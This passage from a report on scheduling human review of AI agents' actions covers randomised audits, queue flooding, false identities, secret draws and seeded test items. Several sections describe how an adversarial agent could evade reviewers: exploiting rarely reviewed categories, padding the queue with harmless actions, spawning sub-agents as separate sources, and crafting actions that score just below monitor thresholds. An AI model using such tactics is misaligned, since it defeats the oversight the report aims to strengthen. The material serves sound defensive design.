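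Das and colleagues proved that a higher penalty never makes the authority worse off, because the authority can cut its audits in proportion and leave behaviour unchanged. In *Audit Games*, by contrast, punishing someone also harms the hospital, which has to weigh that harm against the deterrence. A company that suspends users or shuts down agents faces the same tradeoff. If a reviewer is wrong about one payment in a hundred, a severe penalty will fall on innocent people, and reviewers may become reluctant to report what they see.

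### Randomising the order of hospital alerts

Three studies have applied these ideas to queues of security alerts. The earliest, *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Alert Prioritization* (Laszka, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2017), models a detection system that sorts alerts into types. Investigators go through the types in some order until their time runs out. They choose that order at random, with a set probability for each possible order. The adversary picks an attack, which may raise alerts of several types, and succeeds if investigators reach none of them. Within a type, investigators can open alerts at random so that an attacker gains nothing by timing the attack carefully.

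In this model, the adversary can work out the strategy but can't predict the order that will be drawn. This assumption follows *Kerckhoffs's principle*, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works.

Finding the best probabilities is NP-hard, and the number of possible orders grows very quickly with the number of types. Laszka and colleagues therefore start with a few orders and repeatedly add another that seems likely to improve the result, building each new order one type at a time. With seven types, their method took less than 17 seconds on average, compared with more than nine minutes when they considered every order.

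They also tested the method on five weekdays of access logs from the medical records system at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Over those days, 14,531 users opened patients' records 8,481,767 times and triggered 863,989 alerts, for example because a user and a patient had the same surname. To calculate the exact optimum, the researchers used only three departments, six types of alert and 12 patients as possible targets. The shortcut came very close to the optimum at every budget. This shows that the calculation is practical, but they don't report how much better the result is than an ordinary fixed order.

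Yan, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Get Your Workload in Order*, made that comparison and added a limit on the time each type can take, so that a large type near the front can't use up the whole budget. In a small invented example, investigators could check 10 of about 19 alerts, divided among four types. Under the best policy, they checked at most three alerts of each type and drew one of four orders at random, with probabilities of 39%, 8%, 41% and 12%. The first three types could use no more than nine checks, so the last always had at least one available. Limiting checks on the higher categories can therefore partly replace a guaranteed minimum for the lowest.

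The researchers ran their main test on 28 workdays of Vanderbilt logs with 48.6 million accesses, most of them repeats that they removed. They defined seven types of alert and treated 2,500 possible pairs of an employee and a patient as potential violations. Their policy had lower losses than random orders, random limits, and a fixed order that put the most damaging violations first. The fixed order tended to do very badly because potential violators could predict it. Results were similar for a second dataset of 1,000 credit applications.

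When the hospital could inspect 90 or more alerts a day, less than a quarter of the average number, its modelled loss fell to zero because no violation was worth attempting. This result depends heavily on the assumed penalty of 15 units for being caught, against gains of 10 to 27 and a cost of 1 for each attempt. Without the penalty, deterring someone would take coverage of 90% to 96%. Yan and colleagues call their values ad hoc and say it is unclear how sensitive the results are to them.

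Their results also show starvation. With a budget of 20 alerts a day, the limits were zero for four of the seven types, which together produced about 84% of all alerts. Someone who used this policy as a complete review schedule would learn nothing about most of the queue.

### Training a defence against a learning attacker

The hospital studies model a single round, but an attacker can watch what investigators do and adapt. Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, allow for this with *reinforcement learning*, in which software improves by trial and error. Their attacker sees every alert, knows which ones investigators have opened in the past, and knows the probabilities they will use next. The method works in rounds:

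1. Start with a few simple policies for each side, such as dividing time equally among types.
2. Calculate the best mixture of the defender's current policies against the attacker's, and vice versa.
3. Train one neural network to find the best new attack against the defender's mixture, and another to find the best new defence against the attacker's.
4. Add both to the lists and repeat until neither side improves appreciably.

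In the experiments, the process finished in fewer than 15 rounds. The first experiment used recorded network traffic containing seven kinds of attack, and Suricata, a widely available intrusion detection program. The researchers multiplied the recorded numbers by 100 to imitate a larger network, so harmless activity raised about 92,000 alerts every half hour, of which investigators could open around 1,000. The learned policy did about 50% better than dividing time equally among alert types, and equal division did much better than following Suricata's built-in priorities.

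The second comparison is relevant to a company that can't run such a calculation. Spreading reviews evenly, which requires no model of the attacker, worked better than a known priority order, because a known order let attackers stick to whatever investigators rarely opened.

The second experiment used 284,807 credit card transactions, fewer than 0.2% of them fraudulent. The learned policy typically beat the alternatives by at least 25%. Two of the alternatives were earlier game-theoretic methods that plan for one period at a time, and they sometimes did worse than an equal division. The learned policy was also fairly robust to mistakes about the attacker's resources, which worsened its results by about 5% in the intrusion test and less than 10% in the fraud test.

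### Whether an AI system would calculate like this

All three studies assume an adversary who knows the odds and picks the best response. Tong and colleagues also tested attackers who don't calculate. The learned policy still did best in the intrusion test, but in the fraud test one of the older methods did 8% to 13% better against an attacker who chose the most damaging fraud. Preparing for a calculating adversary can therefore weaken a policy against a cruder one, though the older method did nearly 18% worse once the attacker adapted to it.

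The assumption is partly reasonable for an AI system. An agent that can read the company's files may find the review rules there, and many copies of one model can share what each has seen. A model could also appear to exploit the schedule deliberately without reasoning about it. If developers train it on reviewers' verdicts, training will favour whatever behaviour goes unpunished, and bad behaviour goes unpunished most often where coverage is low.

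Penalties are harder to transfer to AI agents. An employee who looks up a neighbour's medical records risks losing a job, but it is unclear what an agent would stand to lose, or whether the prospect of losing it would affect its behaviour. A company should therefore plan its review coverage of agents as if the penalty were zero, and rely on catching harmful acts and fixing their cause rather than on deterrence.

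Reviewing even a small fraction of actions is useful because agents act so often. If reviewers inspect a random 7% of the actions in a category, a single bad act escapes review 93% of the time, but ten all escape only about half the time, and fifty only about 3% of the time. Since the agents are copies of one model, catching one bad act may let the company correct all of them. Random sampling will usually miss an agent that waits for one chance to do great damage, which is another reason to require approval for the few actions that could cause a catastrophe.

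Most bad outputs will still be honest mistakes, which don't shift toward categories that get less review, so the ranking by harm prevented is right for them. The company can keep that ranking, choose items at random within each category, and use the game only to check whether an adversary could gain far more from some category than from the rest.

### Flooding and false identities

The hospital models leave out one of the easiest tactics, which is changing the number of alerts. Yan and colleagues assume that an adversary has almost no chance of doing this, because a few undetected violations wouldn't be worth the effort. That may be true in a hospital, where each alert requires a person to open a record, but an agent can produce a thousand harmless actions with almost no effort.

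Fair queueing partly solves the problem, because a flood from one source can't take reviewer time from the others. But flooding the queue also lowers the chance that any one of the source's own actions is reviewed. If reviewers check ten of its actions at random, a single bad action has a 50% chance of review among 20 actions and a 1% chance among 1,000. Turan's simulated attacker benefited from the same kind of padding because it tired the reviewer. To prevent this, the company has to limit how much each source can do, or give a source a larger share of reviews when its volume jumps for no clear reason.

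Both remedies depend on knowing who the source is. Suppose 50 customers can trigger refunds, and each has an equal share of review. Someone who opens 150 more accounts controls three-quarters of the shares. In general, k false identities among m honest ones get

k / (k + m)

of the reviewers' time, and k can grow as long as new identities are cheap. An agent that can start sub-agents has the same power if the schedule counts each one as a separate source. Shares and limits should therefore belong to something that an adversary can't easily multiply, such as the employee who started the task, or a customer whose identity the company has checked. All the sub-agents of one task then draw on a single allowance.

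### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

A recent change at arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, shows how such a limit works in practice. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) explains that there used to be a practical limit on how fast anyone could write papers, so volunteer moderators could deal individually with people who greatly exceeded it. AI tools have made that limit uncertain. Submissions rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. That last month's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

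From 1 October 2026, each person may submit up to two papers a month to arXiv. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv works out better practices and improves its moderation tools. A limit of three active submissions has been in force since 2024.

Some details of the rule suit a review queue well. According to 闻乐 (2026), writing for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, a rejected paper still counts towards the limit because moderators have spent time on it. The rule therefore rations moderators' attention. It also discourages authors from slicing one study into several submissions, which arXiv calls "salami papers", since each slice uses up half of a month's allowance. The limit covers all subjects together, as theHigherGeometer (2026) notes in a summary on Mastodon, so nobody can get around it by choosing a different category.

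But a paper counts only against the person who submits it. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around the limit by having different co-authors submit. Five co-authors who take turns can submit ten papers a month within the rules, without using false identities.

Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October, 4.4% more than in September. The average monthly increase over the previous two years was about 2.8%, so the total shows no sign of slowing.

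One month is too little to show that the limit failed. October's total might have been higher without it, and the limit may have stopped the most prolific submitters while others sent more. But a limit per source doesn't limit the total. About 21,000 people submitting two papers each could produce October's figure without breaking the rule. If arXiv's moderators can handle only so many papers a month, they also need a way to choose which to examine closely when everyone stays within the limit.

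A company has more control, since it can limit the total output of its agents as well as the output of each one. If the example company capped review of production changes at 900 minutes a day, it would have at least 600 minutes left for everything else, however many changes arrived. Production changes beyond the cap should wait for approval, because otherwise an adversary could get a dangerous change through unread by flooding the queue.

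### Which parts of the schedule to keep secret

Secrecy can help protect a schedule from people who would exploit it. Tong and colleagues point out that in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, withholding information from an adversary never leaves the company worse off. But customers, regulators and the company's own managers can't judge a schedule they aren't allowed to see. Secrecy can also hide neglect, such as zero coverage of code changes, from people outside the review team who might object.

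Secrecy is also unreliable. Reviewers and former employees know the routine, and users can learn a good deal from which actions prompt a question. Agents may see the review system's records unless the company blocks their access. A strict ranking fails as soon as someone discovers which categories go unread, but randomised coverage is designed for an adversary who already knows the odds. In the game with two categories, the company loses nothing by publishing the figures of 53% and 7%, because an adversary who knows both can expect to gain at most 4.67 units.

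The draw, meaning which items the software has picked for review, must stay secret. Tong and colleagues suggest making the draw after all of a period's alerts have arrived, when it is too late for an attacker to react. If each draw is also independent of earlier ones, an attacker learns nothing new about the next draw by watching past reviews.

The sampling method described earlier divides a day's code changes into blocks and picks one position in each block in advance. Anyone who sees a reviewer open a change early in a block would then know that the rest of the block won't be reviewed. The software should instead wait until a block is complete before choosing. Where harm happens too quickly for that, it can decide whether to select each item as it arrives, independently and with a fixed probability.

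A secret draw lets the company cheat, for instance by drawing again when the software picks an awkward item. An outside auditor can prevent this. Before the day begins, the company gives the auditor a sealed copy of the secret number the software uses to generate its random choices. Afterwards the auditor opens it, repeats the draw on the logged items and checks that reviewers read the selected ones.

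The company can then publish the floors, the approximate odds for each category and the coverage it actually achieved. It has good reason to withhold the exact patterns its monitors search for, since an adversary could use them to write actions that score just below the threshold. But it should let the auditor see them. It should also give items below the threshold some chance of review, so that an adversary who obtains leaked patterns still can't be sure of avoiding review.

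## Testing the schedule and reading the signs of failure

A schedule with sensible floors and a secret draw can still break down on the first busy day. The company can find many faults before launch by replaying past traffic. Software runs several weeks of logged actions through the proposed schedule in order of arrival and records which ones simulated reviewers would have read.

### Replaying past traffic

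*QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator of this kind that Facebook, now Meta, built for its review of posts. The assumptions behind the cμ rule did not hold in the real system, because arrivals and staffing changed over time and a post's severity was unknown until someone reviewed it. Live experiments were also hard to interpret, because each reviewer worked on several queues and a change to one affected the others.

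QUEST replays each review job with its arrival time, classifier score, verdict, review time and the views the post gained while it waited. It tracks jobs that reviewers skip, transfer or reopen. It also models when each reviewer logged in and which kinds of job they could judge. To simulate an election or a staff shortage, it resamples the records to produce more jobs or fewer reviewers.

Facebook used the simulator to plan capacity, decide how much automatically detected content people should check, order jobs within a queue, and divide time between queues. In one capacity example, a proposal to move a queue to reviewers in Texas left total reviewer hours unchanged but raised the share of their time in use from 96.4% to 99.6%. The average time to finish a job rose from 189 seconds to 1,343 seconds, a delay that a manager looking only at total hours would have missed.

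To order jobs within a queue, Facebook tried a form of ageing:

priority = probability that the job needs escalation + α × a term that grows with waiting time

Raising α reduced the number of overdue jobs but made urgent jobs wait longer, and the simulator showed how large this tradeoff would be for the company.

Makhijani and colleagues also warn that strict ranking can starve a queue if all its reviewers can also work on more important ones. They compared a strict order of three segments (A, then B, then C) with a rule that gave 60% of picks to A and C together and 40% to B. The strict order prevented more harm when reviewers were scarce, and the split did better when there were more of them. But most of the valuable jobs were in A and C, and the strict order put B ahead of C, so the result doesn't show that a split beats a well-chosen ranking. The published charts use simulated data with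 disguised scales, so they show the direction of the differences but not their size.

The example company should begin its own replay with cases whose answers it knows. With floors of 20 reviews, an average day should produce 100 reviews of production changes, 217 of payments and 20 in each of the other categories. With two reviewers absent, reviews of production changes should fall to 98 and reviews of payments to 20. Any other result points to a fault in the software.

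*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the limits of replay. Old logs contain only the work that the old rules let into the queue, and a new schedule can change what arrives, for instance if agents retry actions that reviewers refuse. Tuning the schedule on one period and testing it on a later one addresses changing traffic. The company should also replay a very simple policy, such as the ranking with equal floors, in case it does as well as the elaborate one. It can also simulate an outage and then release the backlog to see whether old items crowd out new ones.

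Replay can estimate coverage, gaps and waits for every category, since these depend only on arrivals and review times. It can't show how much harm reviewing code changes would have prevented if nobody has ever reviewed any. It also doesn't model reviewers becoming careless, so the company has to test the real reviewers separately.

### Planted threats at airports

A *seeded item* is a known-bad item that the company places in the queue to see whether the reviewer recognises it. Airports have done this for decades, using a technique called *threat image projection*. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing scanners that randomly displayed fictional weapons and recorded how screeners responded.

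*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on what such tests measure. It covers 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system aimed to put a threat in 2.9% of bags. About 100 planted threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. That is enough to compare groups. For decisions with consequences for an individual, the researchers recommend at least 0.8 and ideally above 0.9, which took averages of 214 and 481 planted threats per screener.

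The number needed rose as average hit rates passed 90%, because the test no longer separated good screeners from very good ones. The screeners may have improved, or they may have learned to recognise images that the system reused.

The researchers also had the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items past the checkpoint. Screeners who did better on planted images also did better on these tests. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the planted images. A catch rate from seeded items is therefore useful for comparing people and spotting changes, but it probably overstates how much reviewers catch in real work.

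Poor fakes are one likely reason. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images for *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* About 34% had visible flaws or showed something implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the system projected the threat onto loose items in a tray, compared with 8% when it used a bag. A seeded payment would be similarly unrealistic if it came from an account that no real customer uses, and reviewers might learn to look for that account.

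Seeds can also be too easy to find. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in research papers to test AI reviewers, which found the first set so easily that the test was useless. Making harder errors required deleting text, such as the sentence that explained how the study calculated its main measure. Reviewers of agents' work similarly need seeds with something missing, such as a payment without the required approval.

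### Paying for effort with sentinel tasks

Seeded items can also motivate reviewers. Suppose an AI drafts each answer, and a careful check takes effort worth 10 cents to the reviewer. If the company pays only for correct final answers, checking changes the reviewer's pay only when the draft is wrong. If 1% of drafts contain errors, the company has to pay at least $10 per correct answer to make checking worthwhile, and if 0.1% do, it has to pay at least $100. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, the payment needed to sustain effort grows without limit as the AI improves.

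Their solution is to plant *sentinel tasks*, in which the AI's answer is deliberately wrong, and to pay a bonus for correcting them. If 5% of tasks are sentinels, a $2 bonus gives the reviewer an expected 10 cents per careful check, however rarely the AI makes a mistake by itself. The company can alter correct AI answers to create sentinels, or reuse real mistakes that people corrected earlier. Real mistakes are harder to recognise as tests, but the company may have few of them.

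In simulations of data labelling, the method reached the same precision as the alternatives while spending 70% to 80% less. The simulated workers were rational, knew the rules and followed an assumed formula for effort, so the savings may not carry over to real reviewers. If reviewers can only approve or reject, someone who rejected everything would collect every bonus, so the company also has to count false alarms.

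In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that judges teaching videos, experts caught 44% of planted errors and wrongly disputed 10% of correct outputs. They revised their ratings in 21% of the cases with planted errors, barely more than the 17% for correct outputs, so some evidently noticed an error but didn't change their rating. A review team should therefore count a planted error as caught only if the reviewer blocks, reverses or escalates the output.

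### What 32 catches out of 40 prove

Suppose a reviewer at the example company catches 32 of 40 seeded payments, or 80%. The *Wilson interval*, a standard range for a proportion, is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n the number of seeds, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here it runs from about 65% to 90%. The result fits a reviewer who misses a third of bad payments and one who misses little more than a tenth. A reviewer with a true catch rate of 70% would score 32 or better about one time in nine.

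Narrowing the range to five points either way takes about 250 seeds. A team can reach roughly that precision sooner by pooling its reviewers' results. If five reviewers together catch 160 of 200 seeds, the interval for the team is 74% to 85%, though the average may hide one poor reviewer.

Until the company has more data, it should set its floors using the lower end of the interval. Detecting a 6.7% bad rate among code changes takes 55 reviews at a catch rate of 80%, 68 at 65%, and 49 at 90%. The company should also measure the catch rate for code changes separately, since someone who is good at spotting bad payments may be poor at reading code.

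Constructed seeds cover only the errors that someone thought of. To find others, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework that Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) wrote for the Australian government, suggests having people judge past items with ample time. Comparing their verdicts with what reviewers catch under a normal workload shows how much reviewers miss because of the workload.

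Some tests should also measure how well reviewers detect errors without the monitor. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that lets its people's skills fade because its automated checker is so good. The people and the checker together detect 99.3% of errors, but detection drops to 21.5% when the checker first fails. With a weaker checker, the organisation keeps its people in practice, and detection is 86.8% with the checker working and 75.0% when it first fails. These numbers come from a model, but in one observational study of colonoscopy, doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their clinics introduced AI.

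### What seeding costs

If each of the five reviewers gets two seeded payments a day, seeding takes 30 minutes of the team's time daily, or 2% of capacity. That time would otherwise prevent about 2 units of harm. Each reviewer sees 40 seeds in 20 working days. At that rate, reaching the airport study's 214 would take five months, and reaching 481 would take nearly a year, so the company shouldn't discipline anyone based on one month's results.

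Under the schedule with floors of 20, ten seeds a day would also raise the share of reviewed payments that are bad from 1% to nearly 6%. This may make reviewers more alert, since people miss rare targets more often. If so, the measured catch rate would apply only while the seeding continues. The company must exclude seeds from its estimates of how many payments are bad, and approving a seed must have no effect, just as the dangerous command in the test of 1,053 coders never ran.

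Hidden tests can make reviewers feel that their employer is trying to trap them. The employer can remove some of that suspicion without spoiling the test by telling reviewers that seeding happens, roughly how often, and how it uses the results. The software should reveal a seed only after the reviewer has decided. Airports give this feedback immediately, partly to keep screeners motivated during long stretches without a real threat.

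### Following a planted attack to a person

Seeds placed directly in front of a reviewer bypass the monitors and filters that decide what reviewers see. To test those, the company has to plant synthetic attacks where agents' actions first enter the system. GovAI recommends that AI companies do the following:

1. Report the share of outputs that they monitor, for each type of deployment.
2. Report the share of synthetic attacks that the system sends to human review.
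3. Report the share of those that reviewers escalate.
4. Report the time between an attack and its detection.
5. Make the synthetic attacks resemble real ones, because otherwise the second and third figures mean little.

Suppose a company plants 100 attacks. Its monitor flags 90, its filters pass 45 of those to people, and reviewers escalate 36. If the company publishes only the monitor's result, outsiders will see a detection rate of 90%, when the whole system catches 36%. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags everything that employees independently flag. GovAI points out that this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour.

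*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and that people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. A planted attack could therefore trigger the monitor every time and still almost never reach a person. The paper also notes that companies disclose such information sporadically and use different measures, which makes comparison difficult.

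When reviewers sample a category purely at random, the company can calculate, without planting any attacks, what share of them would reach a reviewer. If reviewers read 11 of 1,000 code changes, each attack has a 1.1% chance of being read.

### Measures to watch

Reid and colleagues warn that reviewers can be overloaded long before any failure gets through. They recommend setting a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk and tracking how long requests wait for approval, how fast reviewers approve them, and how often reviewers override the agent or catch a seeded error. The example company should calculate six measures for each category, and the last three for each reviewer as well.

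| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Items people reviewed, divided by items in the source system's log | It looks high if the company counts items that only a monitor checked |
| Longest current gap | Time since anyone last reviewed the category | An average of completed gaps omits a category that nobody has returned to |
| Queue age | Age of the oldest admitted item still waiting | It stays low if software discards old items |
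| Minutes per review | Time between opening and deciding, minus inactive time | A reviewer may have the item open without reading it |
| Override rate | Share of reviewed items that the reviewer blocks, reverses or changes | It is low when agents are good and also when reviewers are careless |
| Catch rate | Share of seeded items that the reviewer acts on | It is high if the seeds are easy |

QUEST estimates inactive time from periods without mouse or keyboard activity. This estimate is rough because someone reading a long code change may not touch either.

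### Five failures and their repairs

The measures are most useful in combination:

| Failure | How it shows | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Rubber-stamping | Minutes per review, override rate and catch rate all fall | Lower the daily cap, filter out routine items and rotate reviewers |
| A starved category | Coverage is near zero and the current gap grows by a day every day | Check that its items reach the queue, then give it a floor |
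| A floor met with the easiest items | The number of reviews is on target, but the reviewed items are simpler than the category as a whole | Let software draw the items, and record skipped ones as unreviewed |
| A queue that never empties | Queue age rises week after week, and minutes per review may fall | Admit fewer items, slow or pause low-priority agents, or add reviewers |
| Reviewers choosing their own order | Hard items age while newer, easier ones close, and two people review the same item | Assign items one at a time, and send skipped ones to a named colleague |

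A falling override rate can mean that reviewers are rubber-stamping or that the agents have improved. If reviewers used to reject 2% of code changes and now reject 0.5%, their catch rate on changes with planted errors helps distinguish the two. If that rate is still 80%, the agents have more likely improved, but if it has dropped to 40%, the reviewers are missing more. Urging them to try harder probably won't help. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers who checked agents' work afterwards settled for good-enough shortcuts, and describes these as necessary adaptations to systems too fast and complex to follow.

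An overfull queue can produce the same signs, as in Bartolucci and Vivo's model, so the company should check queue age before blaming the reviewers.

To find out whether reviewers pick easy items, the company needs a measure of difficulty that exists before the review, such as the number of lines in a code change. It can rank each reviewed change by length among all of that day's changes, from 0 for the shortest to 100 for the longest. If changes are selected at random, their average rank should be near 50. With 11 reviews a day for 20 days, an average below about 46 would be unlikely by chance and would suggest that reviewers are avoiding long changes.

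### How Reddit moderators order their queue

Reviewers who can see a whole queue often decide where to start. In *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025) surveyed 110 volunteer moderators on Reddit, where reported and automatically filtered posts collect in a shared queue. Of the 106 who used it, 56 worked through it in sequence at least some of the time. Some started with the newest reports because those discussions were still active, and others with the oldest because that seemed fairer. Others reviewed posts before comments, or reports from people before those from software.

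Several moderators cleared the obvious cases first. Some skipped items they felt unsure about, and not all of them told a colleague. Each choice is reasonable for one person, but if everyone on a team leaves the hard cases to someone else, those cases wait indefinitely. Almost three-quarters of respondents had experienced collisions, in which two moderators worked on the same report. One moderator with a constant backlog complained that collisions wasted time.

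The survey relied on volunteers' descriptions of their own work, so it shows the variety of habits better than it shows how common each one is. One moderator advised newcomers to start with reports from people but started their own work with a queue that also held filtered posts. A company should therefore compare the order in which its software offers items with the order in which reviewers close them, and not rely on asking reviewers how they work.

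Letting reviewers choose what to review has some value. One moderator in the study looked for clusters of reports and dealt with those first. A ranking that scores items one by one can miss such a pattern. The company could give each reviewer a short period every day to follow up suspicions, and count these reviews separately from the random floors.

### An acceptance test for an outside auditor

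The following test takes ten working days at the example company. The auditor chooses the dates and writes the planted items, and the reviewers know only that a test will happen at some point.

1. **Count the items.** For one day, compare each source system's log with the review system. The company fails if it can't account for every item as reviewed, waiting or deliberately left out.
2. **Replay a month that the designers haven't used.** Repeat it with 250 production changes a day, and again with two reviewers absent. Every category must keep its floor each time.
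3. **Repeat the random draw** from the sealed number, and check that reviewers read the selected items. Any they skipped must appear as unreviewed.
4. **Measure the catch rate.** Give reviewers 100 bad payments and ten bad items from each other category, in addition to the floors. This takes about 485 minutes, or 3% of capacity. If the company claims a catch rate of 80%, it fails when reviewers catch fewer than 73 of the payments. A team that really catches 80% would fail about 3% of the time, and one that catches 65% would pass about 6% of the time. Ten items per category can reveal only gross failures. The auditor also re-examines a sample of the real payments that reviewers rejected, in case they passed by rejecting too much.
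5. **Plant synthetic attacks at the start of the process.** Record how many reach a person, how many that person stops, and how long this takes. The company must state its pass marks beforehand, and for payments the time limit should be the hour in which it can still recover the money.
6. **Check the longest gap in every category,** including gaps that are still open, against the promised limit.

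The auditor should repeat the fourth and fifth steps whenever the company gives its agents a new model or changes its monitor.
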